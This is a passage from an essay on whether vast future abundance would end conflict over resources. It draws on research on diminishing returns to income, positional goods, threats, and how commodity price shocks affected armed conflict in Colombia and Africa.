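Values are linear if *k* is 0 and logarithmic if *k* is 1. Estimates for Britain and the United States average about 1.6, which means doubling someone's income makes another dollar worth about a third as much to them. Most of these estimates are based on how households shift spending between years when interest rates change. Older surveys of happiness give about 1.3.

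If *k* is above 1, even an infinite income would add only a limited amount of value. When income grows *R*-fold, a person gets this fraction of the most that growth could ever bring them:

1 − 1/*R*ᵏ⁻¹

| Income multiplied by | Fraction of the possible gain if *k* = 1.2 | Fraction of the possible gain if *k* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 34% |
| 10 | 37% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 94% | 99.97% |

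If a value of 1.6 were right at every level of wealth, personal wants would be satiable and the case for sharing would be stronger than Drexler's. The Planters choose between an equal split and a grab for 90%. Thousandfold growth would raise the grab's break-even chance of success to 99.5%, compared with 92% for logarithmic values.

But the formula assumes that *k* stays the same however rich people get. The American research organisation Equitable Growth (2025) warns that academics know little about the value of another dollar outside incomes of roughly $14,000 to $140,000 after taxes and benefits. That range includes about 85% of US households, but it spans only one tenfold increase. Going from today's energy use per person to an equal share of the Sun's output would take more than thirteen tenfold increases. If *k* fell below 1 at some point and stayed there, the ceiling would disappear.

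### Happiness at higher incomes

Studies of well-being cover higher incomes. In *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans on how they felt and how satisfied they were with their lives. Both measures rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners, with no plateau above $75,000. This result conflicts with an estimate of 1.6, because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit and an estimate of 1.6 implies one. Whether well-being has such a limit matters for the far future.

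European data look different. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used algorithms to estimate the shape of the curve for more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Life satisfaction followed the logarithmic pattern up to household incomes, adjusted for household size, of about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in Britain, and then stopped rising. The American data showed no plateau, but the survey put everyone with $100,000 or more into one group, so it couldn't have shown one above that level.

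Killingsworth later compared American workers with millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthiest groups came close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) puts people earning $100,000 at about 4.6.

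The evidence on the very rich is limited. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues report that the Forbes sample was 49 people from the 1983 list, each worth over $125 million. CBS News reports that the millionaires had about $3 million to $7.9 million. The comparison also does not show that money caused the satisfaction. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, make this objection to an earlier study by Killingsworth and two colleagues. That study also found a partial plateau, in which the least happy people were not significantly happier at incomes above $100,000.

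Some of the apparent benefit of income may come from outranking other people. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, found that in 80% of 109 countries, people's income rank within their country predicted their well-being better than their income did. Growth can't raise everyone's rank, which could help explain why average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite substantial growth. *Economic development and emotional well-being* traces this puzzle to the economist Richard Easterlin.

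The answer scale is another problem. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), researchers almost always assume that going from 4 to 5 on such a scale is the same improvement as going from 5 to 6. If people need ever larger improvements to move up a step, their well-being could rise in a straight line with income while their answers followed a logarithmic curve. The scale also can't record very large gains. If each tenfold increase in income added half a point, someone at 4.6 would reach the top within five such increases.

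Happiness may also be the wrong measure, because planters who care about the number of villages might want a thousand rather than ten even if the extra villages made them no happier.

### Paying for more birds and more forest

Conservation experiments come closer to measuring how much people care about the amount of something good that they will never use. *Scope Insensitivity* describes a well-known one in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. In a similar experiment in the western United States, people offered only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

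This pattern is common but not universal. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a review in which 27 of 59 studies failed to find that people would pay more for a larger amount. In Chung's own experiment, participants watched nine minutes of footage of the Amazon rainforest, either on a tablet or through a virtual-reality headset in a hot, humid room that smelled of wet soil. They then said how much they would pay to protect 20% of the forest and how much to protect 50%. They offered roughly 70% more for two and a half times as much forest, with almost no difference between the tablet and the headset.

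In Chung's experiment, payments were roughly proportional to the amount of forest raised to the power 0.58. At that rate, people would pay about 3,000 times as much for a million times as much forest. The bird experiment implies they would pay only about a third more for a million times as many birds. If the Planters' values followed the Amazon curve, they would have diminishing returns but no ceiling, and the break-even chance for a grab would level off at about 71%, compared with 56% for linear values and 96% for logarithmic values with millionfold growth.

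Payments are an imperfect measure of value, though, because they have to come out of a budget. Someone could think saving a million times as many birds was a million times as good and still have only $88 to spare. Chung lists several explanations for weak responses to scale. People may value each additional unit less, know little about what they are valuing, enjoy contributing whatever it achieves, or picture the same bird or patch of forest regardless of the number. If vague pictures are the cause, better-informed people might care much more about quantity. Chung's participants, who all watched vivid footage, did respond to quantity. But they also saw both options side by side, whereas the bird experiment asked separate groups. Chung's experiment also had no group that didn't watch the footage, so it can't show how much difference the footage made.

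The very rich give away only a small part of their income. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought sees this as weak evidence that people would not spend a much larger share on altruistic aims even if they became vastly richer. The estimate does not show how the rest will be used, since money invested today could later go to a foundation, an heir or personal luxuries.

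### Why the least satiable wants might take over

A linear want could be too weak to notice today and still determine how someone would use a galaxy. In an example from Forethought, a person gets √*x* units of value from spending *x* dollars on personal comforts, and 0.025 units from each dollar spent on something they value linearly. Another dollar of comforts adds about 1/(2√*x*) units, which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. The person therefore spends the first $400 on comforts and everything else on the linear good.

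With $300, this person would spend nothing on the linear good, and an observer could not tell that they wanted it. With a million dollars, they would spend 99.96% of the money on it. This makes it hard to predict from present behaviour how people would use galaxies. The linear want need not be altruistic. Forethought suggests that people might want ever longer lives, more copies of themselves, galaxies to collect or more shrines to their own image.

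Trade could have a similar effect even if most people had no linear wants. Suppose a hundred people own a thousand islands each. Ninety-nine of them want only ten each, and the last wants as many as possible. If the ninety-nine trade the rest of their islands to the last person, perhaps for guarantees of protection, that person ends up with 99% of the islands. Forethought adds that people with diminishing returns would avoid gambles, so they might trade distant resources that someone else may already occupy for safe ones near Earth.

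The online essay *Stratified Utopia* puts about a 5% chance on a future like this, in which the resources near Earth are used to satisfy everyday wants and the distant galaxies are used for boundless ones. It argues that markets, bargaining and even war would all tend to produce this division, because each side would pay or fight hardest for what it valued most.

Over a long time, wealth might also shift towards people who want more. Those who care about the future as much as the present are likely to save more, and Forethought thinks altruists among them might also have more children. If one group's wealth grew one percentage point faster each year than another's, the ratio of their wealth would increase about 21,000-fold in a thousand years. Hanson similarly argues that competition eventually favours whoever plans furthest ahead.

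But this kind of competition favors patient people, and their wants can be limited. For example, wardens who want one forest to last forever are as patient as anyone, but they might stop accumulating wealth once the forest was safe. Their share of total wealth would then shrink, but they would still have what they wanted unless someone took it. An early, permanent division of resources would also leave too little time for this competition to matter.

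### Why modest wants might last

Many of the things people care about are particular places and people. A pilgrim who wants to protect Mecca or the Ganges has no use for a replica in another galaxy, and parents want their own children to do well. *Stratified Utopia* argues that such wants can't grow with the number of galaxies. Its author, who likes weekend parties, isn't excited by the thought of a universe ten times larger, but admits that people might feel differently if they were deciding what to do with real galaxies. This is good evidence that most people have some satiable wants, but much weaker evidence that they have no insatiable ones, and the $400 example shows how little it takes for another want to absorb the rest of their wealth.

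People might choose to keep the values they have. Forethought suspects that many would see a version of themselves that had thought about ethics for millions of years as alien, and would ignore its advice. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that endless moral reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. People with modest wants also have a practical reason to keep them, since larger wants would make them compete for resources they don't need now. They could still compete by accident. If an owner told their AI to make as much money as possible, it would have a goal with no limit, even if the owner wanted only a comfortable life.

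People may instead keep spending a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good. Forethought thinks this matches how people behave today, because those who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had believed rarely give a much larger share of their income.

One way to explain fixed shares is to treat a person as two negotiators, one who cares about personal spending, *x*, and one who cares about spending on a cause, *g*. A Nash bargain maximises the product of their gains. If those gains are √*x* and √*g*, the person spends half on each at every level of wealth. If the negotiator for the cause has linear values and the other has logarithmic ones, the person maximises *g* × ln(1 + *x*), and the share that goes to personal spending falls very slowly as wealth grows. The table compares these bargains with the $400 example, in which the person always buys whatever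 adds the most value.

| Wealth | Share spent on oneself in the $400 example | Bargain with equal shares | Bargain with a linear cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 40% | 50% | 16% |
| $1 million | 0.04% | 50% | 8% |
| $1 trillion | 0.00000004% | 50% | 4% |

With a trillion dollars, the person in the last column would spend about $39 billion on themselves. So if people treat each of their wants as deserving a share, a linear want doesn't have to absorb nearly everything.

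The amount people would pay for the benefits of nature rises more slowly than their income. Drupp, Turk and colleagues, in *Global evidence on the income elasticity* (2023), combined 735 estimates from 396 studies and found that it rises with income raised to a power of about 0.6. Someone ten times richer would therefore pay about four times as much for the same forest, rather than ten times as much, as they would with fixed shares.

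Even if fixed shares described everyone perfectly, we could not infer from them who would be willing to fight. Suppose one Planter values √(*x* × *g*) and another values the logarithm of that amount. Both would split their wealth equally between *x* and *g*. But the first Planter's value rises linearly with total resources, so that Planter would attempt a grab at worse odds than the second would accept. To tell them apart, we would need to see them choose between safe and risky outcomes, and nobody has faced such a choice with galaxies at stake.

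The evidence supports fairly well Drexler's assumption that each extra dollar spent on a person's own life is worth less than the one before. It can't show whether a minority will have unlimited wants, and even a small minority could decide how most resources are used. If ninety-eight of the hundred island owners were content with ten islands each, the other two could still fight over nearly all the rest.

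## Conflicts that more resources do not remove

Even if all hundred owners were content with ten islands each, two could still quarrel if each wanted to be the richest, if both revered the same spring, or if one couldn't bear how the other treated animals. Bostrom and colleagues exclude most such cases by limiting their guarantee to values that face no direct opposition.

### Wanting more than others

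If the Planters and the Wardens each want more islands than the other, no number of islands can satisfy both. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post about Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, gives the example of a contest, where even technology that could turn a mountain into a pile of candy couldn't let everyone come first.

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of a 1976 book, the economist Fred Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy desires for distinction, exclusive access or leadership. He called the objects of these desires *positional goods* but never defined the term clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, which includes beautiful coastlines as well as high rank. Most economists now use the term differently, following Robert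 Frank, to mean goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind.

Abundance may make a contest for rank worse, depending on how the rivals measure a lead. If they compare ratios, a group with 90% of the islands is nine times as rich as its rival, whatever the total. If they count the difference, that group is 0.8 of an island ahead when there is one island and 800 ahead when there are a thousand.

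People care more about rank for some goods than for others. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) describes a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday while others have six and two weeks while others have one, most choose the four weeks. *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a German survey in which respondents most often put rank first for household income and their children's IQ.

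Rank may matter more to people as they get richer. In survey figures quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, 33% of people would rather earn $50,000 while others earn $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earn $200,000. When every amount was four times as large, 48% chose the higher rank. Diminishing returns could explain this, because another $200,000 does less for someone who already has $200,000 than another $50,000 does for someone who has $50,000. If so, diminishing returns make people easier to satisfy with goods but also leave them more attention for rank. *Are there social limits to growth?* argues, however, that status may also become more expensive as societies get richer, so people won't necessarily seek more of it.

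These surveys don't show how much people would sacrifice. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 4,934 Americans in total. In the experiments on income, people chose between situations that differed in their own income, the average income, and what others believed they earned. In one of these, the researchers made it easier to admit to vanity by paying people for guessing which option most others would choose. On average, people in that experiment would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the average by 1%. By that estimate, a 1% rise for everyone is worth more than four fifths of a 1% rise for oneself alone. The experiment covered only incomes from $10,000 to $60,000, but within that range concern for rank takes away a fairly small part of the benefit of growth.

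Drexler's partial answer, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, is that abundance lets large differences in wealth exist alongside high living standards for everyone. This would suit a rich group that wants to stay ahead and a poor group that wants to be comfortable, but not a poor group that wants to overtake the rich one.

Rivals can also agree to compete less. Frank compares contests for rank to an arms race, in which both countries buy more weapons and neither becomes safer. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. If both build a hundred, neither is ahead, and they could have tied with ten each and used the remaining galaxies for something else. *Stratified Utopia* argues that negotiators would usually prevent this kind of waste.

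A deal like this is easiest between equals. A rival in second place would have to accept staying there, and someone who cares only about rank has no use for the savings. Cheating might be easy to spot, though, because a status display such as an art installation has to be seen to impress anyone. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer than others matters to people at most a fifth as much as looking richer.

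Distance may reduce status competition more than extra resources do. Frank argues that people mostly compare themselves with those around them, and that comparisons with people far away in space or time usually don't matter. Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) describes Vlad Tarko's model, which predicts that markets tend to break up the most harmful status contests into many competing hierarchies. Settlers in different galaxies might therefore stop caring which of them has more, although they would still compete with their neighbours.

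### Places with no substitute

People value a beach for itself and would compete for it even if nobody cared about status. Tyssedal argues that this was one of Hirsch's main insights and that later writers lost it by concentrating on comparisons.

Suppose a hundred families want the only ten houses on a bay, and each bids the same fraction of its wealth. If every family becomes a thousand times richer, the same ten families still get the houses and pay a thousand times as much. If the bay is open to everyone, it gets crowded. Hirsch thought that growth had quieted disputes over who gets how much while it was supplying food and housing, and that those disputes would return as people turned to goods like a house on an uncrowded bay.

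The problem would be worst if people became very rich without leaving Earth. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests that in such a world housing could absorb much of the new wealth, as it already does in rich countries.

Access to space would remove some of the competition. The Planters would not need to clear a valley for villages if they could build them elsewhere, which would leave the valley to those who wanted it for its own sake. The supplies Hirsch treats as fixed can also sometimes grow, since people can return farmland to the wild. The Center on Long-Term Risk speculates that some nature lovers might be content with lifelike robot animals or a virtual wilderness.

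More resources do not help two religions that both claim Jerusalem. They could take turns if each only wanted to pray there, but not if each wanted to build its own temple on the same spot. Dividing the future by date has a similar weakness. *Stratified Utopia* considers letting people with everyday values keep everything for a million years before handing it over to people with more exotic aims, but objects that every sacred site would eventually be lost.

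Abundance can also make these disputes harder to settle by trade. On a crowded island, the Planters might give up their claim to a holy spring if the Wardens offered them good farmland. Once the Planters have all the land they want, the Wardens have to find something else to offer.

### What others do with their share

Suppose the Planters run cruel farms and the Wardens think cruelty is terrible wherever it happens. If the two groups split one island, the Wardens object to the farms on the Planters' half. If they instead split a thousand islands and the Planters farm their five hundred in the same way, there is a thousand times as much cruelty. The Wardens may live better at home and still think the world has become worse.

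People object to more than farms. The animal welfarists in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example object to suffering in the wild, so the ecologists can offend them by leaving a forest as it is.

The philosopher Robert Nozick answered such disagreements with a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and can leave one for another. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 79* explains that he excluded only communities that impose their rules on others by force. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* points out that real societies contain many of the people Nozick called "imperialistic utopians", who want everyone to live in the same kind of community.

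Nozick's answer is persuasive when the people in the distant community have chosen to live there and can leave. A Warden who merely finds the Planters' villages ugly has little to complain about. The answer is much less persuasive when applied to farm animals, which can't leave, or to children who have never heard of anywhere else.

New kinds of minds would make consent even less reliable as a test. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving every person a separate utopia arranged by AI, under a few shared rules such as a ban on unwanted torture. In the comments, Thomas Cederborg objects that someone could design a mind that was eager to exist and then suffered without anyone torturing it. Creating such a mind would break none of the rules but would still horrify many people.

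Roko expects people to haggle over what rights they have in each other's utopias, and admits to having no fully satisfactory solution. One suggestion is to let people hide their utopia from some or all others, except for the results of certain tests, such as whether torture is happening there. If the Planters did this, they would hear fewer complaints about ugly villages. But the Wardens, who object to the cruelty itself, could not find out whether the tests had missed any.

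A more promising approach is to trade for better treatment. Forethought gives the example of a society in which most people care little about digital minds. If the majority would give up little by treating those minds well, the minority who do care can offer something in return. The Wardens could similarly offer the Planters a few islands to switch to kinder farms, and abundance would give the Wardens more islands to offer. The deal would fail if the Planters valued the cruelty in itself or already had all the islands they wanted. Such deals also create a bad incentive, because an owner with no interest in cruel farms might threaten to open some in order to be offered islands.

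### Threats

In a trade, neither side thinks the exchange has made the world worse. Forethought contrasts trade with a *threat*, in which one party commits to making the world worse by another's standards unless it gets what it wants. Whether or not the threatened party gives in, it will probably wish the other had never existed.

Threats can bring large gains for little effort. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* describes how Western colonial powers sent warships into East Asian ports and threatened to shell the cities unless rulers signed treaties, which took fewer resources than fighting a war. It also notes that a threat can sometimes prevent a war by making room for negotiation, but a much stronger power can also use threats to dominate a weaker one.

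Forethought worries more about threats to cause harm than about threats to withhold something good, because harm generally gives more leverage for the same sacrifice. Abundance can make that sacrifice smaller. A group that owns five hundred islands and needs only ten could use up the other 490 carrying out threats without losing anything it wants. Cederborg raises a similar problem with another of Roko's ideas, which would let people stop a project in someone else's utopia by destroying an equal amount of their own resources. People with few needs could do this while giving up almost nothing they want, so others would have to take their threats seriously. Modest wants can therefore make a group's threats more credible, even though they also make the group easier to share with.

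How much damage carried-out threats would do depends on how heavily harm counts. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. Even on a view that weighs them equally, a given amount of resources might produce much more harm than good. Suppose a fraction *t* of all resources goes to carrying out the worst possible threats, the rest goes to the best possible uses, and each unit spent on harm counts *w* times as much as a unit spent on good. The value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is then

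1 − (1 + *w*)*t*.

| Weight of harm, *w* | Value left if threats use 1% of resources | Share of resources at which all value is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | −1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | −901% | 0.1% |

The first and third rows are Forethought's examples. If harm and good count equally, threats that use 1% of resources cause a minor loss. If harm counts a hundred times as much, the same threats make the future slightly worse than nothing.

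The benefits of compromise are small compared with the harm that carried-out threats could do. If the animal welfarists weighed harm a hundred times as heavily as good, carrying out threats with only 0.1% of all resources would cancel the ten points the welfarists gained by making a deal with the ecologists instead of fighting.

None of the percentages in the table depends on the total amount of resources, because good and harm both grow in proportion to it. But more resources make the balance worse on views that limit how much good can count but not how much harm can. Suppose ten islands provide all the good that matters to a group, each island used for harm cancels one island's worth of good, and threats lead to 0.01% of all islands being used for harm. With a thousand islands, harm takes up a tenth of an island, which leaves the group with a net 9.9 islands' worth of good. With a million,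 harm takes up a hundred islands and the net value is −90. Such a group would have good reason to prefer the smaller world unless someone could prevent the threats.

These are illustrations. Nobody knows what share of resources would go to carried-out threats, and it might be close to zero. Carrying out a threat usually gains nothing by itself, so both sides have a reason to settle first. There is also little point in threatening someone who never gives in. But people can misjudge each other's resolve, and a party may carry out one threat so that others will believe the next. On a view that counts harm a thousand times as heavily as an equal amount of good, the harm from even one part in a thousand could outweigh the good from the rest.

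Threats do damage even when they succeed and nobody has to carry them out. Forethought suspects that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, in which case they could gradually lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

Laws already prohibit many threats, especially of violence, but Forethought doubts that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably stopped the rest, or that such a system would last. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a threat. Bob can legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. The Wardens might regard the Planters' plan for a cruel farm as extortion, while the Planters might insist that they had always wanted one. Forethought still thinks that preventing such threats is worth a serious effort, even if it means giving up a lot, because carrying them out would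 make the future much worse on most of the moral views it considers.

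## What resource windfalls on Earth have done

Armed groups have fought over many oil fields, mines and farms. Changes in world prices let researchers test whether extra wealth reduces such conflicts or worsens them. When the world price of coffee falls, a coffee-growing valley becomes poorer for reasons that have little to do with its own politics. If violence then rises more there than in places that grow no coffee, the lower price probably caused the difference.

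### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, compared how coffee and oil prices affected violence in about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005. Left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were fighting a civil war at the time. Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, and oil prices rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005. Both changes increased violence. The fall in coffee prices led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks and 6% more casualties in the average coffee-growing municipality, compared with places that grew no coffee. The rise in oil prices led to 13% more paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% more in the average municipality with an oil pipeline.

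Coffee growing takes many workers. When the price fell, rural wages fell too, and joining an armed group became more attractive. The paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the minimum wage. Economists call this the *opportunity cost effect*, because people who earn more from ordinary work give up more by fighting. Oil production employs few people, so a higher oil price does little for wages but leaves more to steal, which Dube and Vargas call the *rapacity effect*. Thieves drilled many holes in Colombia's main oil pipeline.

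Other products followed the same pattern. Violence fell where sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco became more valuable, and rose where coal and gold did. Satellite images showed no sign that the coffee regions had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, a change that could also have explained the violence. Nelson (2023) later found that the link between coffee income and violence holds only for the strongest rebel group in a region.

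Dube and Vargas explain both results with a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which people can either work or raid. More people take up raiding until it pays no better than work. Let *x* be the fraction of people who raid and *S* the share of all income they steal. Let *q* be the income from capital, such as oil wells, divided by what wages would come to if everyone worked. The condition then simplifies to

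*x* = *S* × (1 + *q*).

Suppose the raiders' share is a tenth of the square root of *x*, so that each extra raider adds less than the one before.

| Capital income relative to full wages, *q* | Share of people who raid |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 25% |

If growth makes both wages and capital income a thousand times larger, just as many people raid as before, because the formula doesn't include the size of the economy. Growth reduces raiding only if wages rise faster than capital income.

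That could be a problem in the economies that Drexler and Bostrom and colleagues imagine, where machines do most of the work. New wealth would then come mostly from capital, as it does with oil. A guaranteed income wouldn't necessarily help, because it gives people no extra reason to stop raiding if they keep it either way. But the model also assumes that people choose whatever pays more. Drexler's argument depends on people not doing that, since someone with a thousand times today's income may see little reason to risk their life for more.

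### Mines that pay for more fighting

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa*, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and studied how violence in mining areas changed with the world price of the main local mineral from 1997 to 2010. A mining square normally had a 16.9% chance of some violence in a given year, counting riots and protests as well as battles. A price rise of one standard deviation, which is large but not extraordinary, increased that chance to 22.5%. The researchers estimate that rising mineral prices account for 14% to 24% of the average violence across African countries in those years.

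Captured mines also paid for more fighting. After a rebel group took over a mining area, it fought about three times as much in the following years, including in other parts of the country. Like Hanson's colonists, the rebels could spend what they gained on further fighting, so a larger prize does not necessarily mean that a smaller share of it is wasted.

Some of the violence comes from shutting people out. *Mining Competition and Violent Conflict in Africa* (2025) compares industrial mines where people could also dig by hand with industrial mines where the geology makes that impractical. Price changes affect violence more than three times as strongly where people could dig by hand. The paper attributes 31% to 55% of the link between mining and conflict to violent competition between industrial miners and hand miners for the same deposits.

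How easily rebels can seize a resource matters for oil too. In *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation*, Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei studied 132 countries from 1962 to 2009 and found that oil windfalls made conflict worse in countries with onshore oil but reduced it in countries with offshore oil. A VoxEU column of the same title, about the study, explains that both kinds of oil need similar amounts of capital, so a lack of jobs can't explain the difference. Rebels can loot onshore oil, while income from offshore oil goes to the government, which can spend it on its army.

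Resources in space might be more like offshore oil, at least for groups that have no rockets to reach them. Peace would then depend on one side being much stronger, and the weaker side might get no share.

### What the studies add up to

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combines the results of 46 studies that used world price changes as a natural experiment, chosen from 376 relevant studies. The table gives the average effect on conflict, in standard deviations, of a one-standard-deviation rise in price.

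| Product | Number of estimates | Effect of a price rise on conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 |
| Minerals that people dig by hand | 16 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | No clear effect |
| All products together | 88 | No clear effect |

(The last row also includes ten estimates that mix several products.) The overall result is an average of effects that point in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that more resources leave conflict unchanged. The numbers look tiny, partly because violence varies so much from place to place. But when Blair and colleagues apply the farm estimate to coffee in Peru and Colombia, they calculate that a 190% price rise in the 1990s cut attacks in coffee-growing areas by 55%.

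It is less certain that higher farm prices reduce conflict than that higher oil prices increase it. When Blair and colleagues allow the true effect to differ between settings, the oil estimate stays the same, but the farm estimate shrinks to −0.009 and could be due to chance. Crops differ in how many people they employ. In one of the studies, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit.

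A recent reanalysis strengthens the evidence that higher farm prices make civil war less likely. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalyzed data on 118 low- and middle-income countries in which an earlier study had found no clear effect. The earlier study weighted each price by the country's recent exports, so its price index could change because the country was exporting different things, perhaps as a result of unrest before a war. Ciccone kept the weights fixed and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices made a new civil war about 30% less likely.

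### Shared and captured windfalls

Colombia shows that public money divided among many local governments doesn't always reach the people. A reform in 1991 gave municipalities more of the national budget, and armed groups tried to take it. The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their budgets. Elsewhere, paramilitaries forced officials to award contracts to particular firms and then took 30% of the money.

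Alaska pays nearly every resident an equal dividend most years from a fund built with oil revenue. Norway saves its oil revenue in a state fund and limits how much the government spends each year. Neither has had anything like Colombia's war. But both had working courts and elections before the oil money arrived, so it is hard to know whether sharing the money kept the peace or peaceful politics made the sharing possible. Norway's oil is also under the sea, where rebels would have had trouble reaching it.

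Berman and colleagues offer broader evidence that honest government helps. Rises in mineral prices caused less violence in countries with less corruption, while democracy and the rule of law made little difference. Foreign mining companies that followed codes of social responsibility had less violence around their mines. There is also some evidence that international schemes to trace minerals and publish payments reduced the risk of violence.

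Researchers disagree about what happens when rulers keep the money. A 1970 study of Iran argued that oil income lets a government collect less tax and eventually weakens the state. Blair and colleagues also describe the opposite argument, that rulers can use the money to strengthen the state, and autocrats can use it to buy off or eliminate challengers. Researchers also dispute whether oil keeps autocrats in power, since many oil-rich countries might have been autocracies without it.

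The 46 studies can't settle this, because they measure what happens soon after a price change and these effects could take decades. They also count only armed conflict, so a country might look peaceful in the data even if its ruler had used a windfall to crush all opposition and produce a concentrated future.

### Growing up with growth

Growth may also change how people view others' gains. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, asked 20,400 US residents whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense. The questions covered rich and poor, ethnic groups, citizens and noncitizens, and countries that trade with each other. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most zero-sum.

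People whose families had become better off scored lower. Scores were about 0.02 lower for each step people were above their parents on a five-step income scale, and about 0.02 lower for each step their parents were above their grandparents. These are correlations. People may also misremember how well off their grandparents were, although data on occupations gave a similar result.

National growth shows the same pattern. In an international survey, people placed themselves between the view that people can only get rich at others' expense and the view that wealth can grow enough for everyone. Among 91,029 respondents, those whose countries had grown faster during the first twenty years of their lives gave less zero-sum answers. Growing five percentage points faster each year would make a country about two and a half times richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, but it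 lowers the score by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the same linear relationship held for thousandfold growth over twenty years, or about 41% a year, the score would fall by roughly 0.15, from the middle of the scale to about a third of the way up. The relationship is unlikely to stay linear that far, but the data provide no evidence that growth would make zero-sum thinking disappear.

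In both surveys, people who thought in less zero-sum terms were more open to immigration but less supportive of redistributing income, so less zero-sum thinking doesn't necessarily make people more willing to share. Someone who thinks the Wardens lose nothing when the Planters gain may see no reason for the Planters to share those gains.

These attitudes can also last for generations. Chinoy and colleagues found more zero-sum thinking among people with enslaved ancestors and people who grew up in counties where slavery was common in 1860. If growth became extremely fast within a few years, most adults would still have attitudes formed when growth was slower. Drexler's plan to prepare draft agreements in advance may therefore have to work even among people who don't yet believe that everyone can gain.

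### From a higher price to a thousandfold expansion

We can infer very little from price changes like these about how large the effects of a thousandfold expansion would be. The 137% rise in oil prices was about one and a quarter doublings, whereas a thousandfold increase is about ten. Extending the Colombian result of 13% more attacks to a thousandfold price rise would give roughly twice as many attacks if they rise with the logarithm of the price, but almost a hundred times as many if they rise in proportion to the price increase. We can't determine which curve is right from about one doubling, and the real one could also turn downwards once people were rich enough.

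A higher price is also a different kind of abundance from more land, because it makes the same oil field more valuable without giving rivals separate fields. The studies are therefore better evidence about larger prizes than about having enough for everyone. None of them covers a place where people became so rich that they had nearly everything they wanted. The countries studied are on average 40% as wealthy as the world as a whole and two thirds more prone to conflict. The studies also leave out wars between states.

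Higher wages deter fighting because armed groups need recruits, who could earn a living elsewhere. Even this effect might not hold if machines did the fighting. Higher wages would then no longer make it harder to raise an army, but there would still be something to gain by seizing resources.

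## One owner or many

If machines did the fighting, one group might take everything without the support of an army. Suppose ten groups can either divide a thousand islands equally or fight until one group owns them all, and each group is equally likely to win. Dividing the islands gives each group a hundred for certain, while fighting gives each a 10% chance of getting all thousand.

A group that needs only ten islands gets everything it wants from its hundred. If it fights, it has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. A group with linear values thinks a hundred islands are a tenth as good as a thousand, so it is indifferent between sharing and fighting. The table shows how much a guaranteed tenth is worth to groups with different values, as a percentage of the value of owning everything.

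| How value grows with the number of islands | Value of a certain tenth |
|---|---|
| Satiable (full at ten islands) | 100% |
| Logarithmic (if losers keep one island) | 67% |
| Like the payments for rainforest in Chung's experiment | 26% |
| Linear | 10% |
| With the square of the number | 1% |

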